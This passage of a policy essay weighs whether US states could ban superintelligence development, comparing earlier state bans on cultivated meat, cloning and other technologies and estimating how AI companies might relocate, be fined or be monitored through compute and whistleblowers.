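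*Alternative Protein Laws State Compilation*, by Stone, Christopherson and Whitest, lists similar laws against cultivated meat in Indiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska and Texas, and a five-year ban in South Dakota that began in July 2026. California, where the industry started, has none. Louisiana passed a ban that takes effect only if the US Supreme Court rules that such bans are constitutional. A state could similarly pass a superintelligence ban that takes effect only after two or three other states have passed one.

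State bans on cultivated meat took very little off the market, as Quartz noted in *Seven states have banned a product most people couldn't buy*. When Texas's ban began, Wildtype was selling its salmon at an Austin restaurant, and Upside Foods had made a single sale in the state. Both companies sued Texas in September 2025, when Upside was already suing Florida.

The companies challenging state bans on cultivated meat had not won by the summer of 2026. Upside argued that the federal poultry inspection law overrode Florida's ban, because it stops states from adding their own requirements on ingredients and facilities. In *Upside Foods Inc v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit ruled that this argument was unlikely to succeed, because a ban on the product doesn't regulate how a company makes it. In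 *Wild Type, Inc. v. Shuford* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas rejected the same claim.

This reasoning would help a state defend a superintelligence ban if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, which would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports but does not list prohibition. Upside also lost despite federal approval of its chicken. But in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling meat from pigs too weak to walk, because the state was in effect telling slaughterhouses how to operate. A state that banned only models trained without certain safeguards would invite the same objection. The Texas ruling could also change on appeal. The Institute for Justice's *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2026) argues that sales bans are not automatically exempt.

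The companies also claim that the bans protect local ranchers from outside competition. The Texas judge, Alan Albright, declined to decide whether this claim was likely to succeed. In Florida it was still pending in July 2026, when officials asked the court to dismiss it, according to The National Law Review's *Florida Officials Urge Federal Judge to Dismiss Constitutional Challenge to Cultivated-Meat Ban* (2026). To support it, Upside cites remarks by Simpson and Governor Ron DeSantis about the threat to the state's farmers. The same claim would be hard to make against a California ban on superintelligence, which would restrict the state's own companies.

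Albright refused to suspend the Texas ban partly because it lasts only two years and the companies had little business there. An AI developer would have no customers for superintelligence, but a judge might take its losses more seriously because it could point to the chips and staff it had already paid for.

### How far California resembles these places

| First ban | Was the work under way there? | Length | What followed |
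|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, recombinant DNA, 1976 | Yes, at Harvard and MIT | About seven months, then local rules | Boston considered rules; Congress passed no law |
| California, human cloning, 1997 | None known | Five years, then permanent | At least six more states; no general federal ban |
| Florida, gain-of-function research, 2023 | Not one of the main sites | Permanent | Bills in other states; federal limits on funding only |
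| Tennessee, geoengineering, 2024 | None known | Permanent | Florida and Louisiana; no federal ban |
| Florida, cultivated meat, 2024 | No producers | Permanent | Seven more states, three of them with temporary bans; no federal ban |

Cambridge is the only one of these cases in which officials stopped advanced work that their own residents were doing or about to do, and they let it resume within a year. A California ban on superintelligence would stop the most ambitious work of the state's best-known companies and put its tax revenue at risk. Judging by these cases, a state with no AI laboratory would be a more natural first mover than California, but its ban would achieve less.

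Florida seems less likely to move first on superintelligence than its record suggests. It acted first on pathogens and cultivated meat and was among the first to follow Tennessee on geoengineering, but few Republicans wanted to defend those technologies. Trump does defend frontier AI, and Florida's House deferred to him even on a bill about children and chatbots.

The temporary bans offer supporters in California a more useful model. Johnston's moratorium gave legislators five years to work out which kind of cloning they objected to, and the ban that replaced it has lasted. A deadline also reassures companies that the state will have to revisit the question. But a temporary ban can expire unnoticed, or just as the technology arrives. A two-year halt on superintelligence could lapse before anyone was ready to build it. The next tests come in 2027, when the cultivated meat bans in Indiana and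 Texas will end on June 30 and September 1, respectively, unless legislators extend them.

A superintelligence ban might look symbolic too, because the technology does not exist yet. It would cost little at first, as the cloning ban did in 1997, but the cost and the pressure to repeal the ban would rise as companies got closer to building the technology. Cloning laws have not faced that pressure, because there has never been much money in cloning people.

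The comparison is weakest on investment. None of these activities attracted money on the scale of frontier AI, and banning any of them cost the state very little. California's 1976 halt on new nuclear plants, which the Supreme Court upheld, did defeat large companies in their home state, but those companies were utilities, which can't take their customers to another state.

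## Would a ban work if the companies moved?

Unlike the utilities that fought California's nuclear halt, an AI company usually has its researchers, computers and customers in different places. A state can act only against those within its borders, so the effect of a ban depends on what a company would have to move to avoid it.

### Where the researchers, computers and customers are

Most of the leading American AI companies do their research in California and run their largest data centers in states with cheaper land and power.

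| Company | Headquarters | Main AI research bases | Examples of large AI data center sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | San Francisco | Abilene, Texas |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | San Francisco | New Carlisle, Indiana |
| Google | Mountain View, California | Mountain View and London | Council Bluffs, Iowa; Columbus, Ohio |
| Meta | Menlo Park, California | Menlo Park | New Albany, Ohio; Richland Parish, Louisiana |
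| SpaceX | Starbase, Texas | Palo Alto, California | Memphis, Tennessee |
| Microsoft | Redmond, Washington | Redmond | Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin |

The official address matters least. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, shows that it is a Delaware corporation with its main offices in San Francisco. The address it gives is a mail drop, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and a company could change such an address in a day without moving any researchers.

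AI companies don't appear to publish their revenue by state. The nearest substitute is Anthropic's data on where people use Claude. California accounted for about 25% of US Claude use in September 2025, according to Axios' *California is among the top states for AI use* (2025). Singulariki's *AI in California*, a third-party site built on Anthropic's data, puts the share at 17.6%, but counts only the free and Pro versions. Anthropic found that New York is just behind California in use per person.

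These figures are shares of use, which can differ from shares of revenue because a few large business customers can bring in more than many casual users. The figures also leave out foreign customers. If a company earned 30% of its revenue abroad and a quarter of its US revenue in California, the state would account for 17.5% of the total.

### One company, three bans

Suppose a San Francisco AI company has annual revenue of $40 billion, including $6 billion (15%) from California. It has 5,000 employees, and 400 of them design and run its AI training. It rents computers in Texas and sells in every state. The figures are invented, but the revenue is realistic, since Anthropic's was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

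A California research ban that covered only the computing itself would not stop the training runs, because the chips are in Texas. To work, it would have to cover people in California who design, start or direct a training run. The 400 researchers would then have to drop the project or leave the state. The company could open a laboratory in Austin and offer each of them $1 million to move, which would cost at most $400 million, or 1% of a year's revenue. It would keep all its customers. Losing the researchers who refused to move would do the company more harm. If a quarter stayed in California, it would lose 100 of its most valuable employees and might need months to replace them.

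Under a supply ban, the company could keep its researchers in San Francisco, train the system in Texas, use it internally and sell it in the other 49 states. It could still sell its older models to Californians, so it would lose only part of the $6 billion. It would lose few customers to competitors, because they couldn't sell superintelligence in California either. Some Californian businesses might get around the ban by having an office in Nevada use the system.

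A business-wide ban would make the company choose between developing superintelligence and doing business in California. A company growing fast enough could absorb the loss of six billion dollars a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth at 45% over three months, which he considered a slowdown. A company growing at that rate in the other states would replace a 15% loss of revenue in about six weeks. If New York passed the same ban and accounted for another 8% of revenue, replacing both losses would take about nine weeks. These estimates assume the company could keep growing while it moved thousands of employees, which is doubtful.

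| Ban in California | What it stops | What can move | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ban | Work on superintelligence by people in California | The 400 researchers | Those who won't move, and probably several months |
| Supply ban | Sales of the new system to Californians | Some customers' use of the system | Part of $6 billion a year |
| Business-wide ban | Work in California and Texas, if the company wants to stay | The whole company | All $6 billion a year and its California offices, if it leaves |

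California could combine a research ban with a supply ban, each of which would be easier to defend in court than a law against work done elsewhere. A company that moved its researchers to Austin would be unable to sell the resulting system in California, but it could still build a superintelligence in Texas and keep it for its own use.

### What would a fine cost?

The initiative to create a California AI Safety Commission never reached the November 2026 ballot (Ballotpedia, *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*), but it is still a useful guide to how a state might calculate a fine. *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) set the maximum at 20% of California-derived revenue "during violation period" for a company that expanded its models' capabilities against the commission's order.

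If the San Francisco company ignored such an order for four months, it would earn $2 billion in California in that time, and the fine could reach $400 million, or 1% of its annual revenue. That would cover about four days of what Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business for computing, which will be about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

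If California's share of revenue were 10%, the maximum would fall to about $267 million, and at 25% it would rise to about $667 million. The commission would have decided how to measure the share, for example by billing address or by where users live. If a San Francisco software firm paid $1 billion for AI to build into an app, and 12% of the app's users lived in California, all $1 billion would count as California revenue by billing address, but only $120 million would count by user location.

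A company could reduce the fine further by leaving the state, because once it stopped selling in California it would soon have no California revenue to fine. The initiative also covered only companies that did their main frontier research in California or had at least 100 people there working on frontier AI. The company in this example could have moved its main laboratory to Austin, kept 99 such people in San Francisco, and continued selling throughout California without being subject to the commission. Oldham required 90 days' notice before a company moved its main research, and included a rule against restructuring to evade the act. Those provisions would have slowed a move or exposed a sham one, but they would not have stopped a company that really wanted to leave.

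That design would have given companies a reason to leave California, because a rival with no researchers there would have escaped the rules. A state that wanted its fine to apply even after a company moved could base it on the cost of the training run, as SB 1047 did. But a state may have no authority to fine a company for training done entirely elsewhere.

### Would the companies leave?

During the fight over SB 1047, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Senator Wiener that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Dario Amodei of Anthropic dismissed talk of moving headquarters as theater, because the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever their offices were. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody could test the threat. OpenAI and Anthropic were still based in San Francisco more than a year after he signed SB 53, but that law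 requires so little of them that their staying is weak evidence of how they would respond to a stricter one.

Uber moved an AI project out of California because of a state rule. In December 2016 the state revoked the registrations of 16 self-driving cars that Uber was testing in San Francisco without a permit. Uber trucked them to Arizona the next day. It got a California permit the following March, and a year after that it suspended all its road tests when one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Sixteen cars are much easier to move than a laboratory, but the case shows how quickly a more welcoming state can take in work that California stops.

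Los Angeles Times' *As companies move out of state, is California's $4.25 trillion economy* (2026) reports that more companies have left California than moved in since 2014, with a net loss of 533 in 2023. But the Public Policy Institute of California counted 23,800 companies founded in the state between 2011 and 2021, far more than left for other states. Oracle, Tesla and SpaceX moved their headquarters but kept operations in California. If AI companies did the same, a research ban would still apply to their staff in the state.

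Most of these companies left to cut costs. Hil Davis moved his apparel company from Vernon, near Los Angeles, to a suburb of Austin, where payroll and sales taxes are lower, and called the move "the easiest math you'll ever do". An AI laboratory has less reason to move to cut costs. Davis's whole company had revenue of $7.4 million last year, while Anthropic had $6.6 million per employee. Such a laboratory would gain little from cheaper rent and lose a lot if a few good researchers left.

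Researchers stay in the Bay Area partly because of Stanford and Berkeley and partly because the other laboratories are there. California refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can change employers without moving house. If a single company moved to Austin, its staff would lose that advantage by moving with it, and its rivals in San Francisco would try to hire them. A ban would weaken this reason to stay because it would apply to every laboratory in the state at once. If several of them chose the same city, their researchers would have most of the same alternative employers there.

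A ban would also threaten the companies more than taxes do. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic has built its business plan around recursive self-improvement and expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company that believes this would probably accept an expensive move. The Legislative Analyst's Office said that even the milder initiative might lead companies to change their research and investment in California.

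### How would the state know?

A company can't easily hide a large training run from its suppliers. A run on 100,000 chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, the states' threshold for a frontier model. Throughout that time, someone would have to supply the power and bill for it.

Many AI companies rely on a cloud provider that a state could try to subpoena. Anthropic has long-term cloud contracts worth at least $110 billion with Amazon and roughly $159 billion with Google and Microsoft combined, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*. California could subpoena Google at its headquarters, but a Texas operator with no business in California could insist that the state go through a Texas court. Google and SpaceX can train models on their own computers, so for them there may be no outside provider to subpoena.

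Even complete billing records would show only how much computing a company used. Companies also need vast amounts of computing to serve customers, and using 10^26 operations doesn't by itself produce a superintelligence. The state would need test results, internal messages or a witness to prove a breach.

Employees are the most likely witnesses. Oldham's initiative would have given a whistleblower 15% to 25% of the money if their original information led to penalties above $1 million. On the $400 million fine above, that would be $60 million to $100 million, enough to make up for a lost career. SB 53 offers no such reward, though according to the law firm Sidley it does require a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. Moving the laboratory would weaken this source of evidence. A researcher in Austin could still call officials in Sacramento, but would probably have to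 rely on Texas or federal law for protection against being fired.

Licensed auditors, which Newsom's advisers recommended in November, could see a model's abilities improve during training. But a company determined to break the law could hide a project from them. The auditors would also have to be able to inspect work done in other states. The initiative would have limited the commission's audits to California operations, excluding the computers in Texas.

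All of this takes expert staff, whom California would have to hire from the same small group that the companies recruit from. Oldham's proposal would therefore have let the commission pay more than normal state salaries. The commission would have cost tens of millions of dollars a year. That is modest for overseeing companies that spend billions a month, but far more than a state could justify if the companies had left.

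### Limits on data centers

Texas has leverage over the San Francisco company that California lacks, because the company's computers are in Texas. In August 2026, Texas paused connecting large new data centers to the electricity grid. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat elected governor in November, campaigned for a temporary moratorium on data centers. She told CNN that Texas should "stop what we are doing with data centers" until it had laws to protect residents, according to TechRadar's *‘I hate the way they are taking advantage of Texas’*. In a CNN poll, 75% of Texas respondents opposed building data centers near their homes.

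States have long controlled land use and electricity, so these limits on data centers are much easier to defend in court than a ban on superintelligence. They would also affect companies' plans. Mint reported that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by 2030. Much of that computing has to come from data centers that don't exist yet, and Anthropic told investors that delays could hurt it significantly.

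But a pause on grid connections leaves existing data centers running. The San Francisco company could free up computers for a larger training run by serving fewer customers for a few months. A pause also treats a data center for hospital records the same as one for training frontier models. Hinojosa wants communities to have a say in where data centers go and a share of the benefits, so a developer could meet her conditions and then train any model it liked. These limits slow AI development in general without making superintelligence illegal.

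Limits on data centers would be more effective if another state banned the research. If California stopped the researchers while Texas limited new data centers, a company would have to find somewhere else for both its researchers and its new data centers. New York has already paused data center construction for up to a year, so two of the country's largest states have tried this kind of control for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

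### Would other states follow?

Supporters of state regulation often argue that rules in a large state become national practice. Newsom's 2025 working group thought that targeted rules in California could "reduce compliance burdens on developers and avoid a patchwork approach" by giving other states a blueprint, according to a summary on Slashdot. This has happened with disclosure, where New York and Illinois followed California's SB 53 within ten months.

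A company follows the strictest state's rule everywhere when making one product is cheaper than making two. A supply ban wouldn't have that effect, because withholding a system from Californians would cost a company much less than abandoning it. Similarly, when New York began requiring companies dealing in virtual currency to get a license in 2015, the exchange Kraken stopped serving New Yorkers and carried on in other states.

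Other states could also copy the ban. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress on AI after the Democrats' gains in November. But states that copied SB 53 risked little, because the companies were already complying with it in California. If California banned superintelligence, by contrast, a state without a ban could hope to attract laboratories, highly paid residents and tax revenue. Each additional ban would make the remaining states more attractive, and Texas, with its data centers and no income tax, would be an obvious destination.

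A ban in a few well-chosen states would achieve more than one in many small states. California, Washington, New York and Massachusetts have most of the country's established centers of AI research. If all four banned superintelligence research, a company would have to persuade its staff to move somewhere with fewer universities and employers, which would take longer and lose more of them than a move between these states. Legislators could make the four bans conditional on one another, so that no state risked driving companies away by acting alone.

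A group of states still couldn't stop work from going abroad. Google could shift research to London, where its DeepMind laboratory is based, without building a new team. Chinese developers have no researchers or computers in any US state and could ignore the ban. Export controls and treaties might slow them down, but only the federal government can use those. For companies able to move, a state ban would mostly delay work for as long as it takes to relocate, perhaps several months for the San Francisco company. Unless Congress or foreign governments passed a wider ban in that time, the companies would resume where they had left off.

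Moving would not free a company from every state rule. New York's RAISE Act covers models deployed in the state, so a laboratory in Austin or London would still have to follow the act's disclosure and reporting rules if it sold its models in New York. California would lose more than New York, because the company's offices, executives and potential whistleblowers would no longer be in California.
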